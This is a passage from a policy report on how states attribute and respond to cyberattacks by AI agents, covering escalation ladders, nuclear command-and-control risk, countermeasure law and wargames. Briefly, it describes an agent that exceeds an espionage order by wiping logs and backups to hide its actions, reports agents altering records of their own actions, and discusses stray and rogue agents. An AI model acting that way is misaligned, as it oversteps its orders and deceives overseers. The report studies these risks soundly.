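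The nearest working model for deciding whether a state is responsible comes from chemical weapons. In June 2018, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its Investigation and Identification Team examines witness statements, samples, satellite images and munition fragments, and names a perpetrator when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that party was responsible. In April 2020 the team found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in 2017. A year later, OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights, including the right to vote.

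The Ltamenah case shows that a finding can have consequences even if the investigators have no power to enforce it, but also that reaching one can take three years. A finding that late is useful for sanctions, compensation and the historical record, but it doesn't help a government that has to respond to a port shutdown this week.

Cyber investigators would also have much less evidence. Sarin leaves traces in soil and blood that several laboratories can test, whereas an operator can delete its logs or fabricate new ones. Syria refused to let the team visit the sites, but the team could still interview people who had fled and examine samples from the area. If a hostile state ran an open-weight model on its own computers and refused access, a consortium would have no comparable way to gather evidence. The best evidence might belong to an intelligence service that won't share it. The consortium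 might reach the wrong conclusion without secret evidence, but outsiders could not check a conclusion that relied on it.

Politics would be another obstacle. Russia opposed the Syrian team's mandate and rejected its findings, even though nearly every country belongs to the treaty that bans chemical weapons. No comparable treaty for cyberspace gives investigators a mandate. Keeping governments out of the consortium, as RAND proposed, would protect it from direct interference but give it less authority to demand records. The AI companies with the most expertise might be suspects or competitors of suspects, and would have to stay out of those cases.

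An attribution body would probably work best for accidents, where the accused wants someone to check its story. It could also be the outside body that receives the fingerprints of companies' logs. In the port example, its investigators could check the test instructions without giving the company's secrets to the port's government. Their findings would give that government better grounds for believing the company than a denial from the rival state would.

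## Placing an attack on an escalation ladder

A government that knows who attacked it still has to judge how serious the attack was. It may overlook preparations for war if it ranks the attack too low, or start an escalation with its own response if it ranks the attack too high. Many rankings of hostile acts go back to Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist who set out a ladder of 44 rungs in his 1965 book *On Escalation*.

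### Kahn's ladder

In 1960 Kahn still wrote about escalation as though nobody could control it. According to the British magazine Prospect, the Cuban Missile Crisis two years later suggested that leaders could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step, at least early on.

Kahn's bottom rung is an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously. On the top rung, "spasm war", a state fires its whole arsenal to cause as much destruction as it can, according to a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965). Six thresholds divide the rungs into seven groups, and the first group includes diplomatic gestures and solemn declarations.

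Kahn wanted his escalation ladder to give strategists a list of their options and a way to study how crises grow and die down. Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) stresses that he did not mean it as a template for every crisis. He saw many routes from a minor crisis to all-out war and thought none of them inevitable. In *On Escalation* he also compared escalation to a lift in a seven-floor department store, where each floor offers several options of different intensity.

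A threshold is a line that both sides can see and that each expects the other to hesitate to cross. The clearest example is the line between using and not using nuclear weapons. Alain Enthoven of the US Defense Department compared it to a firebreak, a strip of cleared ground that stops a forest fire. Kahn thought that once a war had started, no other line was as clear or as easy to define. In passages collected by the Hudson Institute, he warned that two or three uses of nuclear weapons would weaken the threshold, and that states can seldom restore a convention once they have broken it.

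Escalation thresholds depend on how each side expects the other to react. Kahn argued that either side in a limited conflict could usually win by doing more, provided the other did not match it. Fear that the other side will react, or overreact, therefore deters escalation more than the drawbacks of the step do. If the two sides place a threshold differently, one can cross the other's without knowing it.

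Cyber conflict has no line as clear as the one between conventional and nuclear weapons. Intruders break into government networks every day, so a break-in does not cross any threshold. The nearest equivalent is probably the line between attacks on computers and armed force. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes cyber conflict as escalating within cyberspace "but not yet out of it".

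Rivals may also have different ladders. In *Reconstructing the Ladder*, Lo, Ng and Lo trace how a state's weapons purchases, public statements, habitual behaviour and location add or remove rungs. After Pakistan-linked terrorists attacked India's parliament in 2001, India took so long to mobilise that it could not retaliate before Pakistan was ready. It then developed a doctrine of small, quick strikes, meant to punish Pakistan without provoking a nuclear response. In 2011 Pakistan tested a short-range nuclear missile, which many observers took as an attempt to move nuclear use further down the ladder. Pakistan might therefore see a raid that Indian planners consider limited as one step from nuclear war.

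China and India have created rungs that the Cold War superpowers never needed. In the Himalayas, both treat supply roads and acclimatising troops to high altitude as escalation. But their soldiers have fought each other with stones while carrying guns, because agreements since 1996 limit the use of firearms.

The same could happen with cyberattacks. A state that routinely hides software in its rivals' power grids may see this as ordinary intelligence work, while a state that has just lived through a winter blackout may see it as a threat to its people.

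### A ladder for attacks by AI agents

The ladder below is an illustration made for this report. No government uses it, and the order is debatable, since wiping a hospital's records could kill more people than wrecking a factory's turbine. It leaves out sabotage of a rival's AI projects, which needs a separate ladder.

| Rung | What the agent does | What the victim observes | What could make the victim misjudge it |
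|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Espionage | Copies files and changes nothing | Odd logins, data leaving the network | The same access would serve an attack, so spying can look like preparation for one |
| 2. Hidden access | Leaves a way back in, or dormant code, in a system such as a power grid | An unexplained account, or a program that does nothing | The code may not reveal who put it there or whether they intend to use it |
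| 3. Reversible disruption | Takes a service offline without damaging it | An outage that ends when the attack does | A technical fault or the victim's own emergency shutdown can cause the same outage |
| 4. Data destruction | Wipes or corrupts data and backups | Machines that will not start, records that do not match | The damage may have spread far beyond the target, or a criminal may have botched an extortion attempt |
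| 5. Physical damage | Makes equipment destroy itself or endangers people | Broken machinery, injuries | False readings can make sabotage look like wear, and in a crisis an ordinary breakdown can look like sabotage |
| 6. Attack on military systems | Disables or misleads radar, logistics or communications | Contradictory data, late supplies | It may look like the start of an invasion or, if the agent entered through a contractor, like ordinary crime |
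| 7. Interference with NC3 | Enters, disrupts or feeds false data to systems that warn of nuclear attack or carry nuclear orders | Gaps in warning data, an intruder close to command systems | The intruder may have wanted only the conventional forces that share the system, or may be a third party |
| 8. Armed force | Supports missiles, aircraft or troops | Explosions and casualties, perhaps with outages | The attack is obvious, but it may be a limited strike or the start of a larger war |

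Espionage and hidden access are especially hard to tell apart from preparation for an attack. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, notes that determining what a piece of malware is for may take longer than leaders have in a crisis. Even if investigators prove that the malware can only spy, its owner could install more harmful malware through the same vulnerability until someone fixes it.

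An attack's place on the ladder depends on its target as well as its effect. Copying files from a tax office and from a submarine base are both espionage, but the second could help an enemy find and sink the submarines. A victim therefore has to consider both what the intruder did and what else it could have reached from the same place.

Attacks on some civilian companies can have military effects that are not obvious at first. In a simulation described in CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an AI agent playing China disrupted private logistics companies that the US military depends on. It then targeted the data that AI-enabled logistics software uses to forecast demand and schedule cargo. A haulage company hit by such an attack might report it to the police as a crime, and the armed forces might learn only later that their plans relied on false data.

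AI agents also create a new source of disagreement, because the operator's order and the agent's act may belong on different rungs. Suppose an intelligence service tells an agent to copy a ministry's files without leaving traces, and the agent wipes the ministry's logs and backups to hide what it did. The ministry responds to the destruction of its data, and the service regards the response as excessive because it ordered only espionage. OpenAI's agents tried to alter the records of their own actions in July 2026, so this kind of overreach is plausible.

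### Why cyberattacks have seldom led to war

Lonergan and Lonergan, in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, give several reasons why decades of cyberattacks between states have led to so little escalation. Secrecy and plausible deniability let a victim take its time and respond quietly, or not at all. Attackers also value access to a rival's network for gathering intelligence, and they usually lose that access if they use it to break something. But Lonergan and Lonergan think cyber operations could lead to inadvertent escalation under a narrow set of conditions involving nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

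NotPetya is a striking case of restraint by states. In 2017 this destructive program, which Western governments attributed to Russia, spread from its targets in Ukraine to companies around the world. It caused billions of dollars in losses and stopped work even at companies in Russia, but no state treated it as a cause for war.

On the illustrative ladder, NotPetya counts as data destruction on a very large scale. States evidently tolerated a great deal of it, but the circumstances favoured restraint because much of the damage abroad looked unintended, and it fell mainly on companies, whose losses could be measured in money. The case is weak evidence of how a government would react if similar software killed patients in hundreds of hospitals.

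Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly built to destroy centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, caused physical damage. It sent the operators readings that looked normal so that they would not discover why the machines were failing. An attack that hides its effects gives the victim less reason to retaliate at once, though it may make the victim distrust its instruments for years.

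Most of this experience comes from fairly calm times. Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that the effect of cyber operations on stability depends on the situation. Since the end of the Cold War, these operations have mostly relieved pressure by giving leaders a way to act without killing anyone. In a serious crisis, other mechanisms could matter more, including one they call "escalation inversion". If they are right, decades of restraint in peacetime are weak evidence of how states would behave in the first days of a war.

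Cyber operations also increasingly accompany armed force, as Just Security notes of the US operations in Iran and Venezuela. A government that has seen outages coincide with missile strikes has reason to treat a sudden outage as a warning, even if the earlier cyberattacks did not cause the fighting.

### What surveys and wargames have found

*Responding to Uncertainty* summarises a 2019 experimental finding by Kreps and Schneider that Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. The public seems to care about the means of attack as well as the damage. The reason is unclear, because people have similar psychological reactions to cyber terrorism and conventional terrorism.

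Leal and Musgrave used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary several features of an imaginary attack to see which ones affect people's choices. Respondents generally favoured retaliation in kind, but accepted escalation as economic damage and casualties rose. They also wanted harsher retaliation against terrorists or state agencies than against individuals and civilian hackers. The relationship between harm and preferred retaliation was not linear. The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) reports that respondents thought billions of dollars of damage deserved the same retaliation as several deaths.

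So the public's threshold for supporting retaliation may lie somewhere around the first deaths, but very large financial losses could reach it too. Kreps and Das, in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, also found that support for retaliation consistently rose when both US parties agreed on who the attacker was.

Other experiments suggest that cyber operations can help leaders avoid using force. Drawing on simulations and surveys, *What do we know about cyber escalation?* (Jensen and Valeriano, 2019) describes cyber operations as an "offramp" from escalation. However, in an online experiment with 800 respondents, reported by The Monkey Cage (2018), people chose to limit escalation only about 43 percent of the time. The results also seemed to depend on the type of government in the scenario.

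Survey respondents answer alone, within minutes, and nothing happens if they are wrong. Wargames come closer to a real decision. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran one with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong rival over a piece of territory. The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four conditions:

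- The team had a way to attack the rival's NC3 and also a weakness in its own.
- The team had a way to attack but no weakness.
- The team had a weakness but no way to attack.
- The team had neither.

The teams faced a mild crisis and then a separate, more intense one. In the mild crisis, 38 of the 115 teams put nuclear forces on alert and none used nuclear weapons. In the intense crisis, 79 of 97 teams put nuclear forces on alert and nine used nuclear weapons. These totals combine all four conditions, so they show the effect of the crisis's severity but can't isolate the effect of the cyber weapons.

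Teams that could attack a rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) tended to become overconfident and plan more aggressive campaigns against the rival's nuclear forces. Teams whose own NC3 was vulnerable sometimes let lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons or relied on automated launch, which makes an accidental launch more likely. Many scholars had expected such a vulnerability to frighten a state into firing first, but the teams did not behave that way.

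According to the archive record, *International Crisis Stability War Game*, the game was one-sided, with nobody playing the rival, and had no umpire to tell the players what their moves had achieved. The study is therefore good evidence about a cabinet's first decisions, but much weaker evidence about how a conflict would escalate as two governments reacted to each other.

### Three pathways to a nuclear crisis

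Researchers use the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" for future AI systems that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. In 2026, some of them compared three ways an attack by such agents could lead to a nuclear crisis.

The agents could attack civilian systems such as banks and hospitals. The disruption might be worse than any so far, but the researchers think governments would probably have time to de-escalate before the conflict became nuclear.

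They could also physically damage infrastructure such as ports and power grids. The researchers are not very worried about this pathway because a state that ordered such damage would probably already be prepared for war. That reasoning covers only deliberate attacks. A company's stray agent could shut down a port when no state was ready for the consequences, and the victim might still interpret the shutdown as the start of a war.

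The researchers worry most about the third pathway, which involves military systems entangled with NC3. Entanglement means that the same satellites, networks or command centres serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An attacker trying to slow down tanks may therefore disable the system that warns of incoming missiles. According to Acton, every nuclear-armed state except Britain has aircraft, missiles or other delivery systems that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. The United States also has early-warning and communications systems that serve both kinds of forces.

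A government that discovers an intruder in its nuclear warning network during a crisis might conclude that a first strike is coming, and its leaders may not have time to find out what happened. A Russian long-range missile would take about 25 minutes to reach the United States. In that time, the US government would have to detect the missile and judge its purpose, and the president would have to decide whether to launch US missiles in response. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review explicitly mentioned a possible nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

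Acton describes three ways a state could wrongly conclude that a rival was attacking its nuclear forces. It could mistake espionage for an attack, malware aimed at its conventional forces could spread into its nuclear systems, or it could blame the rival for something a third party did. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, officials discovered that someone had hacked into military networks. They assumed it was Iraq, but the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

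A state may suspect an attack when there has been none. Since a good cyberattack might leave no visible sign, finding no evidence of one does not fully rule it out. Operators may also prefer to blame a hacker for a failure they would otherwise have to answer for.

It's uncertain how easily anyone could get into NC3. Senior US commanders have called the cyber threat to their current systems "fairly minimal", largely because much of the equipment is old and poorly connected. But in the 1990s the United States discovered a firewall flaw that could have let outsiders send launch orders to its submarines in the Atlantic. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber operations and nuclear weapons* emphasises how hard it is to enter and covertly control such systems remotely. The United States is now replacing the old equipment with digital systems at a cost of more than $77 billion, which will give attackers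 more targets.

How the network is built affects the kind of risk. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, compares networks that depend on a few large hubs with networks of many small, well-connected ones:

| | A few large hubs | Many small hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional systems share the network | Highest risk of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest risk of accidental nuclear use |
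| Separate networks | Highest risk of deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient, but expensive and less efficient |

Separating the networks does not remove the danger if the nuclear network still depends on a few hubs. An attacker would know exactly what it was hitting and could be more confident that a first strike would work. Schneider considers false data more dangerous than outages, because operators who discover that someone has altered a little of their data may stop trusting all of it. These arguments rest on network theory, since nobody has observed a nuclear war to test them against.

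AI agents would add to the risk mainly by making attacks on military networks cheaper and therefore more common. Suppose, as an invented example, that each operation against a rival's military network has an independent 0.1 percent chance of spilling into its nuclear command, control and communications systems. The chance of at least one spill in *n* operations is 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is about 2 percent for 20 operations a year and 39 percent for 500. If AI agents halved the chance per operation to 0.05 percent, 500 operations would still carry a 22 percent risk. A state could therefore make each operation safer but face more danger overall because it runs many more of them, although a spill would not necessarily cause a crisis.

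They might also be less careful, because their failures are harder to foresee. States that know little about a rival's command systems are more likely to hit them by mistake. Criminals may not know or care what a network is for, and stray agents may not take its purpose into account.

### Whether restraint depended on unreliable weapons

Past restraint may have been due less to prudence than to the poor quality of the weapons. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that three problems kept cyber operations from having broad and lasting effects. Attackers could not predict the results with confidence, secrecy rules hampered them, and there were too few experts to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He expects AI agents to help mainly with the shortage of experts. Lawfare has published a similar argument about organisational limits.

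In *Cyberwar's New Frontier* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Rosen and Kraprayoon write that human attackers needed months to prepare and then had to weigh continued access against the risk of discovery. That trade-off limited even the most aggressive states, but Rosen and Kraprayoon think it "may no longer hold". AI agents could hide in many sectors at once, wait, and then delete enough data to stop large parts of an economy. Dubber and Lazar go further in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), describing military agents of this kind as a credible route to catastrophe.

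*Deception and Detection*, an article in the journal International Security, argues that automation helps defenders more than attackers, because attacking requires creative deception. GPT-6 Astra's poor score on evasion in Irregular's test fits that view. AISI's simulated network is weaker evidence against that view than it may seem, because the models there had nobody to deceive.

AI would probably remove some reasons for restraint but not others. If AI agents can quickly find new ways into a target's systems, an attacker loses less by using up its access, which weakens Lonergan and Lonergan's intelligence argument. Secrecy would still give victims room to hold back, and states would still fear armed retaliation, because better weapons do not make a nuclear war any less destructive.

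If Sulmeyer is right about which problem AI relieves most, states will be able to attack far more often without being much better at predicting the effects, which may be the worst combination. In the wargame, teams with a way into the rival's NC3 became bolder, and a state with capable agents might feel the same confidence with less justification. The US think tank CNAS (2025) says fully automated attacks would leave people less able to de-escalate, and it expects AI's unreliability to favour attackers who don't mind collateral damage.

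### Whether conflicts move rung by rung

Critics of escalation ladders object that real conflicts do not escalate one step at a time. Kahn's comparison with a lift suggests he would have agreed. States skip rungs, move down as well as up, and sometimes move in both directions at once. In 2022, for example, the United States increased its military aid to Ukraine while promising not to send troops. States can also escalate sideways by opening a dispute in another region or over another subject, such as trade.

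Lo and colleagues object that Kahn's "show of force" could cover anything from a sponsored terrorist attack to an artillery duel, that many of his nuclear rungs are irrelevant to a state without nuclear weapons, and that he never explained how rungs appear and disappear. They still keep the idea of a single ladder, because distrust spreads from one issue to another. In 2021, for example, China refused to separate cooperation on climate from its wider relations with the United States.

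AI agents strengthen the objection. A human team usually works on a few targets at a time, but one operator's agents could copy files from a ministry, leave dormant code in a power grid and take 300 clinics offline on the same afternoon. Each clinic outage is a reversible disruption, but together they might cause deaths and alarm the public more than a single broken turbine would. A ladder that ranks acts by kind doesn't account for how many there are. An agent could also go from spying to destroying data in minutes, before anyone had decided how to respond to the spying.

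An escalation ladder can help a government decide how serious an act might be, though it is a poor guide to what will happen next. The government does better to place an attack on a range of rungs than on one. Suppose it finds dormant code at a railway company that also moves army equipment. The code is at least hidden access, and it could be preparation for an attack on military systems. Investigators could narrow the range by finding out whether the code can reach the army's scheduling data and whether similar code has turned up at railways that carry no military cargo. If similar code has turned up there, the operator may be collecting access wherever its agents can find it. Until investigators know, the government can remove the code and guard the army's shipments without treating the discovery as the start of a war.

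## Choosing a proportionate response

A government can answer an attack with anything from a private message to armed force. The law sets more conditions on responses that do more harm to the other state. The table lists the main options, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Response | Example | What international law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Private demand | Asking a foreign ministry to have a server disconnected | Nothing |
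| Public naming | A minister blames a foreign intelligence service | No published proof, as far as states have said |
| Prosecution | Charging an officer who ran the attacking agent | Little beyond a fair trial, but domestic courts need proof against a named person |
| Sanctions | Travel bans, frozen accounts, a trade embargo | Nothing if they break no obligation, otherwise the conditions for countermeasures |
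| Cyber operations | Disabling the attacker's servers | Usually consent, necessity or the conditions for countermeasures |
| Armed force | A missile strike on the unit's headquarters | An armed attack, or authorisation by the UN Security Council |

The order is debatable, because a trade embargo can hurt far more people than disabling one server.

### Unfriendly but lawful acts

Lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful act a retorsion. Expelling diplomats, refusing visas and ending voluntary aid are examples. A retorsion needs no legal justification, so a government that uses one against the wrong state loses goodwill but does not break the law.

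Sanctions are retorsions only if they break no obligation. A government may close its ports to a rival's ships unless a treaty gives them a right to enter, in which case the closure is a breach and needs a justification. This is why the Czech Republic's official position, published by the Cyber Policy Portal, lists trade embargoes and financial sanctions among possible countermeasures.

Prosecutors can charge a person but not an AI agent. Hacking laws usually require intent, so engineers who lose control of a test agent may have committed no crime, however much damage it does. The victim would then have to claim compensation or rely on regulators in the home country of the engineers' company.

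### Countermeasures and their limits

A countermeasure is an act that would be unlawful if the other state had not broken international law first, and it may be aimed only at the state responsible. If criminals attack from a foreign country, the victim state can take countermeasures against that country only for the country's own breach, such as failing to act on a warning. CCDCOE's *Scenario 06* examines a case like this, in which the lawfulness of countermeasures depends partly on whether due diligence is a binding duty in cyberspace.

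Allies have less freedom to respond than the victim. Chatham House's *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (2024) concludes that a state not injured by the breach may not take its own countermeasures, but may help the victim carry out countermeasures. But Estonia argued in 2019 that uninjured states may take them too.

A countermeasure must aim to make the other state comply with the law. The Czech position explicitly excludes retribution. Denmark's position, also on the Cyber Policy Portal, allows countermeasures only while the other state continues its illegal acts. Taken literally, that would rule them out after an attack by an AI agent that did its damage in an hour and stopped. Britain holds, according to CCDCOE, that brief cyber operations forming a wider pattern may together amount to a wrongful act that justifies a response. The International Law Commission's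 Articles also let a victim state use countermeasures to obtain compensation, which the responsible state still owes after the attack has ended.

The United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality* requires a countermeasure to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights involved. (Article 51 of the UN Charter is a separate provision on self-defence.) The countermeasure doesn't have to be of the same kind as the wrong. In 1978 France stopped the US airline Pan Am from switching to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris, and the United States responded by moving to bar some Air France flights to Los Angeles. Arbitrators accepted the American measure and said that proportionality can at best be judged approximately.

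In 1997 the International Court of Justice took a stricter view of a response by Czechoslovakia. After Hungary abandoned its part of a joint dam project, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the Danube's water along their shared border. The court held that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

A countermeasure should also be reversible as far as possible. Encrypting an attacker's server and keeping the key is easier to undo than wiping it, though the attacker cannot recover the time the server was unusable. Denmark acknowledges that it is unclear what reversibility means for cyber operations.

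Before responding, the victim should normally call on the other state to stop, announce its decision to respond and offer to negotiate. The Articles allow urgent measures without this notice. Britain does not accept that states always have to give notice. A warning would let an attacker move its agents to other servers.

Countermeasures must never involve force or violate fundamental human rights. CCDCOE notes that a government that takes them on a mistaken belief may itself be held responsible for a wrongful act. Chatham House adds that neither states nor courts have worked out the conditions for countermeasures in much detail, so a government's lawyers could reasonably disagree about a particular case.

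### Acting when no state is guilty

A stray AI agent may threaten a country even when no state has done anything wrong. The plea of necessity covers the threatened country's response in some of these cases. In 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and leaked oil. Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the remaining oil. Liberia had not wronged Britain, and the International Law Commission uses the case to illustrate necessity.

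A state can plead necessity only if its act is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent danger, and does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states it affects. A state that contributed to the danger cannot use the plea. In the Danube case, Hungary argued that the dams threatened its environment and drinking water, but the court found that the danger was not imminent and that Hungary had other ways to deal with it.

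Many pleas of necessity involving AI agents will fail the "only way" condition. A government could not rely on necessity to disable a foreign data centre if the provider would close the account on request, or if the victim could safely disconnect its own machines. The plea is stronger if an agent is inside a hospital network that has to stay online and nobody at the provider is answering. Even then, the state that acts may owe compensation for the damage. Asking the other government for permission is simpler, since consent makes an intrusion lawful.

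### When a state may use force

The UN Charter prohibits the use of force except with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In its *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice limited the term "armed attack" to the gravest uses of force. The United States has long maintained that any illegal use of force can justify self-defence.

Most governments judge whether a cyberattack counts as an armed attack by its scale and effects. One that kills as many people as a bombing would probably qualify. Governments are less sure about attacks that cause no physical damage. In a 2021 United Nations collection of national positions, Singapore says that a cyberattack causing a long outage of its critical infrastructure might be an armed attack even if nobody dies and nothing is physically damaged, and the Netherlands observes that states have reached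 no consensus on such cases.

Self-defence must be necessary and proportionate. In 1988 a mine badly damaged a US warship in the Persian Gulf without killing anyone. In response, the United States destroyed two Iranian oil complexes and attacked Iranian ships. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2003 that the United States had not proved who laid the mine, and that its response would have been disproportionate even if it had. The court also gave some weight to whether an attacker had specifically aimed at the United States. On that reasoning, harm caused accidentally by a stray AI agent would probably not be an armed attack, though lawyers disagree about how much intent matters.

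### Two meanings of proportionality

When a state responds to a wrong by another state, proportionality limits how much it may do. A countermeasure is measured against the injury, and force in self-defence mainly against what it takes to stop the attack. A separate proportionality rule protects civilians during war. It prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects, and it binds both sides, whoever started the war.

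A response can satisfy one rule and break the other. Suppose a military cyber unit disables a country's air traffic control and 200 people die. That country may use force in self-defence. Suppose it then bombs a power station that supplies both the unit and a hospital, expecting 30 patients to die, although the unit's own generators will start within an hour. The strike is small compared with the original attack, but the expected civilian deaths are excessive for an hour's advantage. By contrast, the court objected to the size of the American operation of 1988 as an answer to one damaged ship, not to the number of civilians it harmed.

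### Answering with an agent nobody can fully predict

Some armed forces are already training to use AI agents for attack. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that CCDCOE included agents in its November 2026 exercise for offensive cyber operations. Breaking Defense reports that after a US Army tabletop exercise, an adviser wondered whether commanders should accept more risk from agents in wartime than in peacetime.

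No treaty specifically prohibits a state from using an agent whose steps it can't foresee. But a state has to judge the likely effects of a countermeasure to know whether it is proportionate, and the law of war prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit. So it matters whether the state can confine the harm, even if it can't predict the agent's steps. An agent that can reach only one server, and can only disconnect it, might do so in many ways without harming anyone else, whereas an agent with open access to the internet and an order to "stop the attack" could end up in almost any connected system.

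Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, worries that very strict rules would reward whoever attacks first. He wants victims to have some leeway in judging proportionality if they have taken every feasible precaution. They would have to map the rival's networks beforehand, use other systems to monitor the autonomous agent carrying out the response, regularly review its performance, and help repair unintended damage, including in third countries. He accepts that a general duty to take such precautions in countermeasures is still emerging, but he already sees them as useful evidence that a state took care.

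Repair is the most original of these precautions, but it can't help someone who died during an outage. Mapping involves reconnaissance, which the rival may mistake for preparation for an attack.

Average damage is a poor test of whether an agent is safe enough to use. Suppose an attack costs a state $20 million, and the agent it plans to use in response has a 95 percent chance of causing $2 million of damage and a 5 percent chance of spreading to hospitals and causing $300 million. The average is $16.9 million, which is less than the state lost. But there is a 5 percent chance that the response would do fifteen times as much damage as the original attack. The state would be accountable for that damage, and could hardly call it unforeseeable if it knew of the risk. It should use a narrower tool, even one less likely to work.

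### How the suspected author changed the advice

Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise, also tested how experts choose a response before they know who attacked. Players advised the US president during a global cyberattack and learned only a week into the scenario that AI agents were behind it. Smith and colleagues, who published the results in October 2025, held four two-hour runs with 50 participants in total. Seventeen were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts.

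In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Other countries reported similar attacks. By the second turn, the agents were spreading worldwide and had begun taking over factories.

The advice depended heavily on the suspect:

- If China was responsible, participants considered the attack an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would also forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
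- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks before it spread further.

A president who acts on the first suspicion will find it hard to switch to the third. Ships sent towards Taiwan can turn round, but China will have put its own forces on alert by then and may see a sudden request to cooperate on network security as a trick. Allies and the public will have heard that China killed 26 people. The participants regarded these options as mutually exclusive. Smith and colleagues did not count how many people changed their advice between turns or measure how damaging a reversal would be, so the exercise is better evidence that the options are incompatible than of how much damage switching would do.

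Participants therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis. But fear of a second attack pushed them towards more aggressive action, even though they were unsure about the first.

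### What CSIS's players thought was proportionate

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran three games about deadly cyberattacks on the United States. Senior experts from government, industry and research played cabinet members, and at the end the researchers asked them whether the country was at war. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, 2025) concludes that policymakers have no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict.

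| Scenario | Deaths | Confidence in attribution | What players leaned towards | At war? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia: winter blackout as Moscow renews its war on Ukraine | A handful, indirect | Very low, with two security firms disagreeing | Cyber operations, and limited military signals such as troops to Poland | 6 yes, 4 no |
| China: poisoned water in Chicago during a blockade of Taiwan | Tens | Low | A matching cyber response, and forces to the region | 9 yes, 2 no |
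| Iran: breach of the Hoover Dam | Thousands | High | Military strikes together with cyberattacks | 8 yes, 1 no |

The players used "proportional" constantly but meant different things by it. Some wanted to match the damage, while others asked what Moscow would regard as escalation or what would satisfy the American public. One wanted a visible response because nobody would know about a covert one. Legal proportionality doesn't depend on public satisfaction, so voters might find a lawful response weak or be satisfied by an unlawful one.

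Cyber retaliation disappointed nearly all the players. In the Russia game, an expert said that cyberattacks on Russian infrastructure would take weeks to prepare. Another player doubted that they would do much harm, because Russians were used to unreliable services. AI agents may shorten the preparation, but that would also give investigators less time to find out who was responsible for the original attack.

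Most players in CSIS's games thought the attacker's intent didn't matter. One said, "I care less about their intent. I care about changing their risk calculus." Ignoring intent would be a dangerous habit in a conflict with AI agents, because retaliation can't change the calculation behind an attack that nobody ordered. Pressure might still make a government supervise its companies better. RAND's players, whose scenario included a possible rogue AI, wanted a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack. The difference may come from the scenarios, because a state was behind the attack in all three CSIS games.

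CSIS's July 2026 tabletop exercise, Red Kraken, was about where to defend rather than how to retaliate. Members of two House committees played the US government in a 2027 crisis over Taiwan, against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese operations. Each side divided limited tokens among ten possible targets and won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The Americans spread their defences, and the agent concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for roughly three to five days while rail and aviation kept running.

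CSIS thinks China would benefit mainly from the time Washington lost while working out whether Beijing was signalling, preparing for war or starting one. So an attacker, at least one about to move troops, may want the victim to investigate slowly. But the victim can respond to those troops before settling who attacked the ports. In CSIS's earlier China game, players prepared to send forces because of China's openly declared blockade, while the attribution of the poisoning was still weak.

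### What small expert exercises can show

These exercises are useful for revealing disagreements and missing information before a crisis. A single session can reveal that experienced people disagree about whether a deadly blackout is an act of war, or that they have no list of systems to disconnect. It can't show how often real governments would make a particular choice.

Six of the ten players in the Russia game voted "at war", as did eight of the nine in the Iran game. If the players had been a random sample of policymakers, the Russia vote would be compatible with anything from about 26 to 88 percent of all policymakers agreeing, and the Iran vote with about 52 to almost 100 percent. These ranges overlap considerably. The players were not a random sample, and they had just spent the session persuading one another, so each game is closer to one observation than to ten independent ones.

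The games also varied several factors at once. Iran killed the most people, was the weakest opponent and was the most clearly guilty, so it is unclear which of these led the players to choose military strikes. Harding and colleagues acknowledge this and propose 30 to 40 further games that vary the factors separately. RAND ran a companion exercise, Cyber Surprise, six times, but it used a different scenario, so combining its results with those from the four runs of Robot Insurgency would not separate the factors either.

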